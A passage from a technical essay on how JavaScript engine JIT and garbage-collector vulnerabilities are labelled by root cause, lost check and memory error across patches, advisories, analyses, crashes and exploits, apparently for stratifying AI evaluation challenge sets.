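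| Incorrect resource management | 11.62% | Improper allocation; incorrect reference tracking; incorrect mark-and-sweep |
| Incorrect control flow handling | 3.32% | None |
| Others | 5.39% | None |

("Mark-and-sweep" is the garbage collector's procedure of marking the objects still in use and releasing the rest.)

The six symptom categories are the three memory errors, erroneous functionality without a crash, validation failure, and a small group of unclear cases.

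The lists of causes and symptoms each have a category for types. "Incorrect type handling" is a cause, a mistake in the engine's code for working out, converting or assigning types. "Type confusion" is a symptom that occurs in memory when the program runs. A bug can have the first without the second. For example, the cause of CVE-2019-13728 is classified as incorrect type handling, but its symptom was an out-of-bounds write.

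The same symptom can also have different causes. In ChakraCore, incorrect type handling caused 38 of the 73 bugs (52.05%), but 41 had type confusion as their symptom, so at least three of those type confusions must have had another kind of cause. In SpiderMonkey, incorrect garbage collection caused seven bugs, but 11 had use-after-free as their symptom, so at least four of those had another kind of cause. The labels "type bug" and "memory-management bug" are therefore ambiguous on their own, because each could refer to the cause or the symptom.

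A bug can also fit two categories on the list of causes. Ma and colleagues put incorrect range speculation under data structures, but define it as an error in predicting a variable's range during optimisation. By that definition, every such error occurs in the optimiser and could also count as an error in an optimisation algorithm.

Defining the root cause as the earliest defect can resolve some of these cases. By that rule, Ma and colleagues correctly classify the cause of CVE-2020-9802 as an incorrect optimisation algorithm, because the wrong range came later. The rule does not help with CVE-2019-5782, in which the range analysis was itself at fault. Both categories describe that defect, so labellers need a further rule, perhaps to choose the more specific category.

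Wrong guesses about types and ranges also occur in optimising compilers but appear in other rows of the table, so the 18.67% for optimisation algorithms is not the total share of bugs in those compilers.

None of the 15 categories specifically covers side-effect modelling errors. "Incorrect optimisation algorithm" probably fits CVE-2019-9810 best. For CVE-2019-17026, a labeller who starts from Mozilla's description could argue for "incorrect type consistency assumption", which means the engine wrongly expects a type to stay the same. The engine-specific scheme could therefore put these two bugs in different categories, as CWE does, unless the labellers agree on a rule for alias information.

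### An old problem with vulnerability taxonomies

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) found this problem in three earlier schemes for classifying security flaws, known as PA, RISOS and Aslam. They start from biology, where a taxonomy gives each species exactly one place. They then show that two example flaws could each have several classifications under all three schemes, depending on the classifier's viewpoint and how abstractly they described the flaw.

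Labels for the same engine bug can differ in which step they name and in how abstractly they describe it. For CVE-2019-9810, a compiler developer and someone watching the program's memory would name different steps. Even for a single step, the root cause, Mozilla used both a specific name, "incorrect alias information", and a more general one, "Coding: Logical Error".

Choosing a label is hard partly because people want one taxonomy to serve several purposes. Bishop and Bailey wanted theirs to help designers anticipate flaws, to describe flaws in a form useful for detection, to show what related flaws have in common and to let a monitoring program notice attacks. The best label for an engine bug depends on the purpose. A compiler developer who wants to anticipate the next bug needs a label that names the cause, whereas a program that monitors for attacks is more likely to detect the memory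 error.

Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, proposed breaking each vulnerability into "primitive conditions" instead. He hypothesized that preventing these conditions would prevent vulnerabilities, including undiscovered ones. This approach suits CVE-2019-17026, where the failure required both a wrong record and an instruction that accepted negative indices. A labeller could list both conditions without deciding which was the real defect. However, a bug can then belong to several groups, so the groups no longer divide a challenge set into separate parts.

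The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs NVD, has developed a more formal alternative, the Bugs Framework, which describes a vulnerability as a chain of causes and consequences (Bojanova, *Bugs Framework (BF)*, 2024). According to Inside Cybersecurity, NIST criticizes CWE and CVE for lacking strict methods to track the weaknesses behind a vulnerability or to work back from a failure to its root cause.

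NIST's *BF Vulnerability Specification Model* explains that when one vulnerability leads to another in a chain, developers must fix the bug in the first to avoid the failure. Some attacks need several separate chains to meet at their final errors, and then fixing the bug in any one of them is enough. CVE-2019-9810 fits the first pattern, since Mozilla corrected the faulty record at the start of its chain.

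NIST claims that the framework's weakness types are "orthogonal", meaning they don't overlap. If that holds for engine bugs, it would remove some disputes, such as whether a faulty range analysis is a range error or an optimisation error. An evaluator would still have to choose which link of the chain to use to form strata, because a complete chain contains all of them.

Translating existing labels into the new system is also unlikely to improve them. NVD has given CWE labels to more than 200,000 CVE records, and Bojanova (2026) reports that 60% of them map to only two of the framework's broad types, with over 68,000 under input checks and over 46,000 under memory. A record labeled only CWE-119 doesn't contain the cause of the bug, so someone would have to trace the bug again to find it.

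### One label or several fields

Evaluators can give each bug a single class under a fixed rule, such as "name the earliest defect", or record the cause, the lost check, the memory error and the component in separate fields.

The best argument for a single label is that it puts every bug in exactly one stratum. Stratifying by combinations of fields quickly produces groups too small to use. Ma and colleagues' 15 causes and six symptoms have 90 possible combinations, so even all 241 vulnerabilities would average fewer than three per combination. Most challenge sets will probably be smaller than that.

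Choosing a rule in advance also limits evaluators' freedom to pick a comparison after seeing the results. With four fields, they could compare an AI system's scores by each one and publish whichever comparison looked most striking. A single label also requires only one judgement per bug, and each judgement may take hours of reading a compiler's source code.

The argument for several fields is easiest to see with real bugs. These four have all appeared in the traces above:

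| Bug | Root cause | Lost check | Memory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-9810 | Side-effect modelling error | Bounds check | Out-of-bounds access |
| CVE-2019-17026 | Side-effect modelling error | Type check or bounds check | Type confusion or out-of-bounds access |
| CVE-2020-9802 | Incorrect common-subexpression elimination | Bounds check | Out-of-bounds access |
| CVE-2019-9813 | Outdated type information | Check on the object's layout | Type confusion |

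Sorting by root cause groups CVE-2019-9810 with CVE-2019-17026, while sorting by memory error groups it with CVE-2020-9802. Each grouping is useful for some purpose, and an evaluator who stores all the fields can sort by any of them later without studying the bugs again. A labeller who cannot establish the memory error can also mark that field unknown and still record the cause.

Separate fields help only if their values describe different things. In *A comprehensive study on security bug characteristics*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2021) sorted 1,076 security bugs from five projects, about half of them from Firefox, by category, root cause, consequence and location. They decided against using CWE for the category after seeing NIST and the Apache Software Foundation choose different entries for one bug, CVE-2017-7668. NIST called it improper input validation and Apache called it a buffer over-read,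 but the first may well be the cause and the second its consequence.

But their fields don't always separate causes from consequences either. Their root causes include "memory error", which accounts for about 42% of the bugs. They also list "memory operation" as a category and memory as a location. A labeller could fill all three fields for an out-of-bounds write without explaining why the write happened. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by treating memory errors only as symptoms.

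MITRE has partly moved towards fields. Since version 5.0, CWE entries can list "dimensions", such as the technology and behaviour involved. For CWE-733, these include "compiler" and "optimization". Entries can also have a relationship called "Overlaps", for the uncommon case in which they partly cover the same weaknesses. These additions describe the entries, not individual bugs. A bug in which type confusion leads to an out-of-bounds write would still need both entries, even if the entries themselves did not overlap.

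Evaluators can combine the two approaches by recording several fields for each bug and deciding before testing which one will define the strata. Each bug then falls into only one stratum, and the other fields remain available for later questions, but this takes more work per bug.

If evaluators can record only two fields, the root cause and the memory error are probably the best pair, because neither reliably predicts the other, as the examples above show. The memory error often indicates which check was lost, at least among compiler bugs, and the root cause usually indicates the component.

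## Reading labels from patches, advisories, analyses, crashes and exploits

Few labellers have time to trace every bug from scratch. Ma and colleagues report that analysing one engine vulnerability can take from several hours to days. Most labels therefore come from records that other people made for other purposes, and the class a bug is given depends partly on which record the labeller reads.

| Label source | Who makes it, and when | What they can see | Class it tends to give |
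|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Engine developers, usually before the bug is public | The bug report, the source code and private discussions | Component and root cause |
| Advisory or CVE record | The browser's maker, around the release of the fix | Everything the developers know, though they may publish little of it | Memory error |
| Root-cause analysis | A security researcher, often months after the fix | The patch and sometimes the exploit | Root cause, often with a memory error in the title |
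| Crash | A testing tool, at the moment of failure | The state of the program when it stopped | Memory error or failed internal check |
| Exploit | An attacker, contestant or researcher, at any time | Whatever the exploit needs | Memory error and the capabilities gained from it |

### Patches

A patch is usually the best evidence of a bug's cause, because it contains the code the developers changed. The file names alone often identify the component. Mo, in *CVE-2021-37975*, examines a patch to two files in V8's garbage collector. Part of the patch only reorganises code, so Mo picks out the few lines that fix the bug. The collector looks for live objects in repeated passes, and it could stop before it had found them all. The new lines make it continue until a pass processes nothing. A labeller can therefore record that the collector misses objects still in use, and infer that the memory error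 is a use-after-free.

Component names can mislead, however. V8 does its range analysis in a component called the Typer, because it treats a range such as "an integer from 0 to 2" as a kind of type. Glazunov (2021), a researcher at Project Zero, calls mistakes in this component "typer bugs". A labeller who sees a patch to the Typer might write "type confusion", although the compiler may only have miscalculated a number, and the usual result is an out-of-bounds access.

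The form of a patch can be misleading too. CVE-2017-0234 is a bug in ChakraCore, whose compiler deleted the bounds checks for certain arrays because it assumed that every access would stay within a 4 GB limit. According to Ma and colleagues, the patch adds range checks. These run inside the compiler and determine whether it may delete the bounds check in the compiled program, so Ma and colleagues classify the cause as an incorrect optimisation algorithm. Someone skimming the patch might mistake the new checks for a bounds check that a programmer had forgotten.

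Developers sometimes change several phases at once. CVE-2019-13764, the V8 range-analysis error that led to a wrong array length, needed two patches. The analysis had overlooked that a loop's counter could become NaN, the value JavaScript uses when a calculation has no numerical answer. The first patch added a test for this, but Glazunov found that the test covered only some of the ways it could happen. The second patch made the analysis fall back on a more cautious estimate for a wider group of loops. It also changed the code that creates arrays, so that an array's length always matches the memory reserved for it. (By moving an existing check, it accidentally introduced another security bug as well.)

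A labeller who read only the array part of the second patch might label the bug an error in array creation. That label accurately describes a later step, but the original mistake was in the range analysis.

Hardening patches are even less direct evidence, because they change a later phase to reduce the harm from a whole family of mistakes rather than correct the cause of any particular bug. If a bug's tracker entry links to a hardening patch for bounds-check elimination, a labeller could easily blame that phase for a mistake made in an earlier one.

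Despite these cases, patches generally seem to fix the root cause. Ma and colleagues found that developers had done so for all 43 of their multi-step bugs. On that evidence, a labeller who has only the patch should usually start by assuming that the failure began in the code the patch changes.

The result of 43 out of 43 may be partly circular, though, because the researchers used patches and developers' discussions to identify the root causes. If they treated the repaired code as the root cause, they would always find that the patch fixed it.

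Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that 25% of the zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix is available) that researchers detected in 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public. Project Zero thinks more thorough investigation and patching might have prevented these, and criticises patches that fail to fix the root cause correctly and comprehensively.

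The two findings are compatible. Project Zero counted zero-days in many kinds of software, while Ma and colleagues looked only at JavaScript engines. A patch can also be in the right place but incomplete, as the first fix for CVE-2019-13764 was. For labelling, a patch's location matters more than its completeness. An incomplete patch to the range analysis still shows that the range analysis is the faulty phase, although a labeller who relies on it may describe the mistake too narrowly.

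A second patch for the same bug, or a slightly altered test that still fails after the first patch, is a good sign that this has happened. In either case, the labeller should compare the two versions of the fix before recording the cause.

### Advisories and CVE records

Browser makers publish an advisory when they release a fix. Many users haven't installed the update yet, so the makers have a reason to withhold details. Readers often get only a short title, even though the people who wrote the advisory may know more about the bug than anyone else.

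CIRCL's *CVE-2021-30551 (GCVE-0-2021-30551)* (2021) and *CVE-2021-30632 (GCVE-0-2021-30632)* (2021) are copies of CVE records for Chrome. The first description begins "Type confusion in V8" and the second begins "Out of bounds write in V8". Apart from these words and the Chrome version, the descriptions are identical, and both continue with a remote attacker who could potentially exploit heap corruption through a crafted web page. The class, a memory error in both cases, is therefore all that a reader learns about what went wrong.

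A later analysis of CVE-2021-30632 uses a different class. Project Zero's *CVE-2021-30632* has "Type confusion in Global property access" in its title, and places the bug where V8's tracking of changes to objects' layouts meets its handling of property access. The labels "out-of-bounds write" and "type confusion" don't necessarily conflict, since code that relies on the wrong layout can write outside an object, as happened in CVE-2019-13728. But a developer couldn't locate the faulty code from either label.

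CVE records also have a field for the CWE class, but its format varies between records. For CVE-2021-30632, the field contains both the words "Out of bounds write" and the number CWE-787. For CVE-2021-30551, it contains only the words "Type Confusion", so someone who searches for CWE-843, the number for type confusion, could miss the record.

In the record for CVE-2019-9810, this field contains Mozilla's free-text description of the cause. CIRCL's machine-readable version, *CVE-2019-9810 (GCVE-0-2019-9810)* (2019), gives that entry the type "text" and no catalogue number, and lists NVD's CWE-119 in a separate part of the file.

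A person who opens the record learns the root cause from Mozilla's text under the heading "CWE", but a program that collects only CWE numbers discards that text and keeps CWE-119. An evaluator who builds strata automatically could therefore lose the better label without noticing.

The contents of the field can also change. CIRCL's copy of the record for CVE-2019-17026 now has two entries, Mozilla's free-text title and CWE-843. Mozilla published the record in March 2020, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment in February 2025, and the latest update dates from October 2025. Someone may have added CWE-843 years after the original text. Two labellers who consulted the record at different times could therefore have copied different classes, so it is worth noting the date along with the label.

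Browser vendors also differ in how much they disclose. Mozilla's advisory for CVE-2019-9810 named the cause, the missing check and the memory error, while Apple described CVE-2020-9802 only as a logic issue. If an evaluator takes every label from advisories, SpiderMonkey bugs may appear to have more specific causes than JavaScriptCore bugs just because Mozilla publishes more detail.

A labeller can often detect a poor advisory label by comparing the record's description with its CWE field. When the two differ, as in CVE-2019-9810, they probably describe different steps of the failure. Comparing the advisory with the patch is a better test when the description and CWE field agree. For example, if the advisory describes an out-of-bounds write but the patch changes how the engine tracks types, the advisory probably omits the cause.

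### Root-cause analyses

Security researchers write root-cause analyses after the fix, when they can study the patch and sometimes the exploit. Project Zero began writing them systematically in late 2019 and published its first batch in July 2020. Stone (2020) introduces the batch and says the aim is to learn as much as possible from each zero-day attackers have used. Her template has a field for the bug class, followed by sections on the vulnerability, the exploit method, related bugs and possible improvements. One question is whether developers could eliminate the entire bug class.

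That question encourages analysts to name a cause, because developers can look for a compiler's wrong assumptions more easily than for "type confusion" in general. But the template has no fixed list of classes, so each analyst chooses the wording.

Four of the analyses show how much the wording varies: *CVE-2019-11707* (Groß, 2020), Groß's (2020) account of CVE-2019-17026, *CVE-2020-6418* (Groß and Glazunov, 2020) and Mo's account of CVE-2021-37975.

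| Bug | Class in the title | "Bug class" field | Did the analyst have the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-11707, SpiderMonkey | Type confusion | "Incorrect Speculation Guards in JIT" | Yes |
| CVE-2019-17026, SpiderMonkey | Type confusion | "Incorrect side-effect modelling in JIT Compiler" | No |
| CVE-2020-6418, V8 | Incorrect side-effect modelling, leading to type confusions | "Incorrect side-effect modelling in JIT Compiler" | Yes |
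| CVE-2021-37975, V8 | Garbage collector logic bug | "Logic bug, but the result is use-after-free" | "N/A" |

None of the fields contains a CWE number. For the two SpiderMonkey bugs, the title gives the memory error and the field gives a cause, so a labeller who reads only Project Zero's list of titles will classify them differently from one who opens each page.

CVE-2019-11707 has a third possible label. The bug involves pop, the method that removes and returns an array's last element. An array can inherit elements from another object, its prototype, and the compiler failed to guard against pop returning one of these. Groß describes two ways this could go wrong. The inherited element could have a different type from the one the compiler expected, which is how his fuzzer triggered the bug. Reading the element could also run the page's code, although the compiler had assumed that pop had no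 side effects. The attackers used this second route.

Someone might label the bug "type confusion" based on the fuzzer's test, or "side-effect modelling error" based on the attackers' exploit. Groß's field lists the missing guard, which both the test and the exploit depend on, so it is the best root-cause label of the three. "Side-effect modelling error" normally describes a cause, but here the compiler's incorrect assumption about side effects arguably follows from the missing guard.

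The field for CVE-2020-6418 is less accurate than the explanation that follows it. Groß and Glazunov chose "incorrect side-effect modelling", but they explain that this time V8 correctly recorded the operation in question, which creates an object, as having side effects. The error was in a different part of the compiler, which used such records to check whether information about an object's type was still valid. That part treated the operation as a special case and ignored its side effects.

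CVE-2020-6418 isn't quite a side-effect modelling error, because the record was correct. It belongs in the same broad family as CVE-2019-9810, since both compilers relied on information that a side effect could have made out of date. But the two bugs would require different changes in a test that asks an AI system to repair them. Groß and Glazunov describe CVE-2020-6418 as quite different from all the other side-effect bugs they could think of.

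Mo's field for CVE-2021-37975 gives both the memory error, "use-after-free", and the cause, "logic bug", though the second label is nearly as vague as "Coding: Logical Error" in Mozilla's tracker. His detailed explanation is much more useful. The garbage collector mishandled entries in collections such as WeakMap, which keep a value alive only as long as its key is alive. Mo also lists CVE-2021-37977, which appears to be the same mistake in another of Chrome's garbage collectors, a connection that a search for logic bugs would not reveal.

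Some analysis titles describe a sequence of steps. In the title of *CVE-2021-4102*, Tiszka writes that incorrect node elision "leads to unexpected WriteBarrier elision". V8's compiler removed an instruction it should have kept, and as a result it also left out a write barrier. The title doesn't mention a memory error. A labeller who knows that a missing write barrier can cause a use-after-free might infer one from the title, but should confirm it in the analysis.

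These problems also occur in recent write-ups outside Project Zero. In *Fuzzing to Zero-Day*, Sakura calls CVE-2025-2135 a type confusion in V8, then traces the root cause to a function called InferMapsUnsafe, which failed to handle aliasing, where two references lead to the same object. The mistake in CVE-2020-6418 was in a function with nearly the same name and the same task of inferring an object's layout, a similarity that isn't apparent from the title alone.

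Analysts work with different amounts of evidence. Groß had the exploit for CVE-2019-11707, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase had provided, but only the patch for CVE-2019-17026. Mo, who works outside Google at GitHub Security Lab, writes in his longer post for the lab that he had only public information about CVE-2021-37975. He could still explain the cause in detail because V8's source code and patches are open. Having an exploit probably helps analysts more with working out the exploit path than with finding the root cause.

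The main practical problem with analyses is that they are often published late. Groß's analysis of CVE-2019-17026 appeared about seven months after the patch, and his analysis of CVE-2019-11707 about 13 months after. Stone says that Project Zero was catching up on older cases and intended to publish later ones promptly. Even so, an evaluator who wants recent bugs, perhaps to avoid ones an AI system saw in training, will find fewer analyses.

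Coverage is also selective. Project Zero tracked 20 zero-days for 2019, in products including phones, operating systems and browsers, and completed analyses for eight of them. The collection includes only zero-days that attackers used and somebody noticed. A challenge set built from these analyses would have good labels but would provide little evidence about ordinary engine bugs.

Analyses can also contain errors. In Stone's list, CVE-2019-11707 is missing a digit and appears as CVE-2019-1107, so a script that matches bugs to analyses by number would miss it. Errors in the bug class are harder to spot, but the labeller can usually check the class against the detailed explanation. If the "bug class" field doesn't follow from the explanation, as with CVE-2020-6418, the explanation should take priority.

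### Crashes

A crash label usually comes from a tool that can examine only the program's state when it stopped. The tool can't detect that a compiler deleted a check several phases earlier. The label also depends on the engine's build configuration.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems, describes a bug in Maglev, one of V8's optimising compilers, that Google's automated fuzzing service reported in October 2025. A five-line test makes a debug build stop at a failed assertion, which is an internal consistency check. In a release build, the same test only produces a TypeError, JavaScript's ordinary response when a program uses a value of the wrong type.

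A labeller using the debug build would record a validation failure. A labeller using the release build might reasonably conclude that there was no security bug, because a TypeError is often correct behaviour. Both would be wrong about what the bug can do, since a different input causes an out-of-bounds read in the release build. The benchmark classifies the bug as a type confusion.

Ma and colleagues say that 65.5% of validation failures can become memory errors in release builds. A failed assertion is therefore a reason to look for a memory error, but it doesn't establish that there is one. It can also help identify the cause, because an assertion may stop the program closer to the original mistake than a crash in a release build would.

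For *An Empirical Study of Prioritizing JavaScript Engine Crashes via Machine Learning* (2019), Park, Kim and Son collected test programs for 165 security bugs and 174 other bugs in V8, SpiderMonkey and ChakraCore. They ran each program on up to four builds, with debug and release versions for two processor architectures. The 339 programs produced 766 crashes, so one bug often had several crash records.

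The researchers also tried AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool that detects memory errors as a program runs and assigns a class to each. It gave one of two uninformative labels to 190 of 232 crashes from security bugs (82%). It labelled 148 "invalid-memory-access" and 42 "not-segv", which means only that the program stopped for some reason other than a memory-access violation. It labelled just four crashes as use-after-free and none as type confusion.

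This is probably because engines manage much of their own memory. An engine reserves a large block and divides it among JavaScript objects, so a tool that checks the bounds of ordinary allocations may not detect an access that crosses from one object into the next. The program then keeps running until it does something that the tool or the operating system can detect as invalid, which may be long after the original memory error.

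The same two labels also covered 188 of 214 crashes from bugs unrelated to security, so they are of little use even for separating security bugs from others. These results are from 2019, and newer tools or better-instrumented engines may do better, but a crash-based label still needs support from another source.

The function where the program crashed may be more informative than the error class. Park and colleagues cite one earlier study in which developers had fixed 40% of bugs in the crashing function, and another in which researchers located 50.6% of faults by examining that function. Neither figure is specific to JIT compilers. For a compiler bug, the crashing function probably does not contain the mistake, because the failure often occurs in the generated code or in a runtime routine.

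Some bugs don't cause a crash. Groß and Glazunov point out that side-effect bugs normally produce no visible misbehaviour unless developers have added special checks to the compiler. Groß's short test for CVE-2019-17026, which only returns a wrong number, is typical. An evaluator who chooses bugs from crash reports will probably underrepresent side-effect modelling errors, even if the labels are accurate.

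Developers can make crashes more informative by checking the compiler's assumptions at runtime. Groß reports that Mozilla added a simple check that no side effects occur while the engine runs an operation the compiler assumes has none. A failed check shows which assumption was wrong before any memory error occurs. The check found another instance of the same pattern, though it was not a security bug. Unlike most crashes, a crash from such a check is good evidence for a root-cause label.

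Other bugs cause a crash only some of the time. Mo's test for CVE-2021-37975 depends partly on chance, because the order of entries in a collection varies between runs. V8 has a setting that removes this randomness, but Mo warns that using it may stop the bug from appearing. One failed attempt to reproduce a crash is therefore weak evidence that the label, or the engine version, is wrong.

Park and colleagues found that many bug reports didn't say which engine version they concerned, so the researchers often had to choose one by the date of the patch or the report. Three graduate students spent nine months identifying and validating the 339 bugs and their reports. To check a crash label, a labeller should run the test on debug and release builds of the vulnerable version and on the patched version. If the class differs between the debug and release builds, it depends on the build as well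 as the bug.

### Exploits and the version they target

An exploit is strong evidence that a bug can cause a memory error, but its author may not know why. doar-e started from a public demonstration of CVE-2019-9810 and admitted that he wrote his exploit "without understanding one bit of the root-cause". He investigated the cause afterwards, guided by the title of Mozilla's bug report and by the patch, both of which pointed to alias analysis. The exploit alone would have supported the label "out-of-bounds access", but identifying the bug as a "side-effect modelling error" required the bug report and the patch.

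Exploits may also involve more than one memory error. For CVE-2019-11707, Groß lists an out-of-bounds array access followed by a type confusion. Mo outlines two possible ways to exploit the use-after-free in CVE-2021-37975, one of which turns it into a type confusion. A labeller who looked only at the later part of such an exploit could put a garbage-collector bug in the same class as a compiler's missing type check. It is usually better to record the first memory error, because the later ones depend more on the exploit author's choices.

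Even the first part of an exploit depends on the engine version. For example, V8's developers changed what range errors could do.

| Date | Event | Route from a wrong range to an out-of-bounds access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2018 | Developers patch CVE-2019-5782 | The compiler deletes a bounds check |
| Later | CVE-2019-5755 follows the same trigger chain | The compiler deletes a bounds check |
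| 7 February 2019 | Developers harden bounds-check elimination | The previous route no longer works |
| November 2019 | Researchers report CVE-2019-13764 | The engine creates an array with the wrong length |

Ma and colleagues explain that fixing the mistake behind CVE-2019-5782 did not stop other range errors, such as CVE-2019-5755, from following the same chain.

The hardening made the compiler keep bounds checks even when its analysis indicated they could not fail. According to Glazunov, the compiler marked them as "aborting", so a failed check deliberately stops the program. The compiler could still compute a wrong range, but that error could no longer cause an out-of-bounds access by removing the check.

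Attackers exploited CVE-2019-13764 in a different way. V8 used the wrong range when it created an array, so the array's recorded length was larger than the memory reserved for it. Later bounds checks still ran, but compared the index with that incorrect length and so allowed out-of-bounds accesses.

CVE-2019-5782, CVE-2019-5755 and CVE-2019-13764 all began with a range error and could end in an out-of-bounds access. The label "incorrectly deleted bounds check" is accurate for the first two but wrong for the exploit of CVE-2019-13764, in which the checks were present. A labeller who knew V8 mainly from older exploits could easily apply it there by habit.

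The crash evidence for CVE-2019-13764 was misleading in a different way, because it didn't reveal the memory error. Two researchers found and reported the bug through fuzzing, but their test could only make the engine stop deliberately. V8's engineers first rated the bug as low severity, then raised the rating to high after an internal discussion. Project Zero later obtained an exploit that attackers had used against Chrome 73 to 78 on Android. It triggered the same mistake as the researchers' test and showed that the bug could cause an out-of-bounds access.

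The same range error could have made V8 delete a bounds check in January 2019 and stop deliberately in March, without any change to the faulty code. The label for the lost check should therefore describe the version in the challenge set, which may not be the version that a published exploit targeted. Later changes can also block the newer exploit route, which relies on a mismatch between an array's length and its memory. The second patch for CVE-2019-13764 did so, and such an exploit would therefore fail on later versions even if the range analysis contained another mistake.

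## Measuring how often labels disagree

The examples so far show that one bug can have different classes in different records, but not how often this happens. No published study seems to have compared advisories, patches, analyses and exploits for the same set of engine bugs. An evaluator can still compare the labels of a few well-documented bugs by hand, and can learn something from research on how people label engine bugs and how databases classify vulnerabilities in general.

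### Eight bugs in several records

The table compares labels for eight patched bugs. A dash means that the comparison leaves out that label.

| Bug | Advisory title or CVE description | CWE | What the patch corrected | Class in the analysis | Memory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-17463, V8 | Incorrect side effect annotation | None | The annotation for ObjectCreate | Side-effect modelling error | Type confusion |
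| CVE-2019-5782, V8 | Incorrect optimization assumptions | CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | Range analysis | Range-analysis error | Out-of-bounds access |
| CVE-2019-9810, SpiderMonkey | Incorrect alias information | CWE-119, memory-buffer error | The side-effect record for slice | Side-effect modelling error | Out-of-bounds access |
| CVE-2019-17026, SpiderMonkey | Type confusion | CWE-843, type confusion | The side-effect record for two array writes | Side-effect modelling error | Type confusion or out-of-bounds access |
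| CVE-2020-6418, V8 | Type confusion | – | – | Side-effect modelling error | Type confusion |
| CVE-2020-9802, JavaScriptCore | Logic issue | – | – | Incorrect common-subexpression elimination | Out-of-bounds access |
| CVE-2021-30632, V8 | Out-of-bounds write | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | An assumption about object layouts | Type confusion | Type confusion, then out-of-bounds access |
| CVE-2023-3420, V8 | Type confusion caused by incorrect side-effect modelling | – | – | Side-effect modelling error | Type confusion |

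CVE-2018-17463 has the most varied public labels of the eight. The compiler had the wrong side-effect annotation for ObjectCreate, an operation that creates an object. An article in Phrack, a hacker magazine, gives the subject of the patch as "Fix ObjectCreate's side effect annotation". The description in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2018-17463*, also mentions the annotation, but the record links to an exploit whose title describes the bug as a type confusion. Rapid7's *Google Chrome Vulnerability* (2018) has the title "Remote code execution in V8", which describes what an attacker gains. The copy of GitHub's advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-JJM4-89HR-GF27* (2022) repeats the official description but lists no CWE number.

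The description and class field for CVE-2019-5782 don't match. CIRCL's *CVE-2019-5782 (GCVE-0-2019-5782)* (2019) has "Incorrect optimization assumptions" in the description but "Inappropriate implementation" in the class field, a phrase that would fit almost any bug. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-5PV8-CGH5-22F2* (2022), and Aqua Security's *CVE-2019-5782* (2019) both list the bug as an out-of-bounds read, which GitHub gives as CWE-125. "Read" is probably too narrow, since a program that has lost a bounds check can usually write outside an array as well as read there.

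Rikhsiev (2023), in *CVE-2020-6418 Type Confusion V8*, reports that CVE-2020-6418 was publicly classified as type confusion. His own heading is "Incorrect Optimization", so his page has separate labels for the memory error and its cause.

The patch for CVE-2021-30632 contains much more information than any of the bug's labels. V8 had compiled code that stored objects in a global variable, assuming the objects would have a particular layout. If V8 already considered that layout unstable, a later change to it didn't make the engine discard the compiled code. The developers had considered this case and left a comment in the source code arguing that it was safe. As Project Zero's analysis shows, the patch deletes the comment and stops the compiler from optimising such a store. The root cause was therefore a mistaken safety argument, which appears in neither Google's (2021) title for the bug nor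 the class listed in the analysis.

CVE-2023-3420 is the only one of the eight whose advisory title includes both the cause and the memory error. GitHub Security Lab called it a type confusion "caused by incorrect side effect modelling of JSStackCheck". V8 had marked this operation as free of side effects, but it can run other functions when it handles interrupts from other threads. The mistake is much like the one in CVE-2018-17463. The lab's longer post, *Getting RCE in Chrome with incorrect side effect in the JIT compiler* (2023), puts the cause in the title and calls the bug a type confusion in the first sentence.

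### Counting the disagreements

The number of disagreements depends on which labels one compares:

| Labels compared | Bugs with both labels | Bugs given different classes |
|---|---|---|
| CWE and patch | 4 | 4 |
| Advisory title or CVE description, and CWE | 4 | 2 |
| Advisory title or CVE description, and analysis | 8 | 3 |
| Patch and analysis | 5 | 1 |

All four CWE numbers are for memory errors, and all four patches correct something the compiler had wrongly assumed or recorded. Advisories and CVE descriptions are less consistent. For CVE-2019-5782 and CVE-2019-9810, they give the cause, so they differ from the CWE number. For CVE-2019-17026, CVE-2020-6418 and CVE-2021-30632, they differ from the analysis instead.

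These counts involve some judgement. CVE-2020-9802 counts as an agreement because "logic issue" is too vague to conflict with the analysis of the bug. The count for CVE-2019-17026 uses Mozilla's title, "type confusion". Using Mozilla's description instead, which starts with incorrect alias information, would raise the second row from two to three and lower the third from three to two.

If two labels disagree only when they cannot both be true, hardly any of the eight bugs' labels disagree. The closest case is CVE-2020-6418, whose analysis lists a class that doesn't fit its own explanation. The other bugs' labels mostly name different steps or describe the same step with different precision.

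These counts don't measure how often labels disagree among engine bugs in general. People analysed these bugs because attackers had used them or because they were instructive, and several are in the table because their labels differ. Even if the four bugs in the first row had been a random sample, four disagreements out of four would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 40%.

Agreement between records is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one record is often copied from another. For CVE-2021-30632, NVD lists CWE-787 from both its own analysts, who added it in October 2021, four days after the record appeared, and CISA, which added it in January 2025. The description already contained CWE-787's name, "Out of bounds write", so both could have chosen the number without examining the bug. CISA also keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and CIRCL's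 copy of the catalogue entry for this bug lists CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow. CISA has therefore given the bug two CWE numbers, although they are compatible because a heap-based buffer overflow is a kind of out-of-bounds write.

Patches and analyses aren't independent either. Groß inferred the cause of CVE-2019-17026 from its patch, so labels based on the patch and on his analysis were almost certain to match. In a better test, one person would label the bug from the patch, and another, who hasn't seen the patch, would label it from a different source.

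The same analyst can also choose labels differently from one bug to the next. For CVE-2020-16009, another V8 bug, Groß (2021) entered "Type Confusion" as the bug class, although his explanation begins with the cause, "Incorrect Map deprecation in V8" (a Map is V8's description of an object's layout). For CVE-2019-17026, he had entered the cause as the bug class.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

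Evaluators who label their own bugs can measure disagreement more carefully. The simplest measure is the percentage of bugs on which two labellers agree. Cohen's kappa corrects that percentage for the agreement they would reach by guessing.

Suppose that one person labels 40 bugs from their patches and another labels the same bugs from exploits. Each must choose either "modelling error" or "bounds error". The numbers in this example are invented:

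| | Exploit label: modelling | Exploit label: bounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patch label: modelling** | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| **Patch label: bounds** | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| **Total** | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The labellers agree on 12 + 16 = 28 bugs, so the observed agreement is 28/40 = 0.70.

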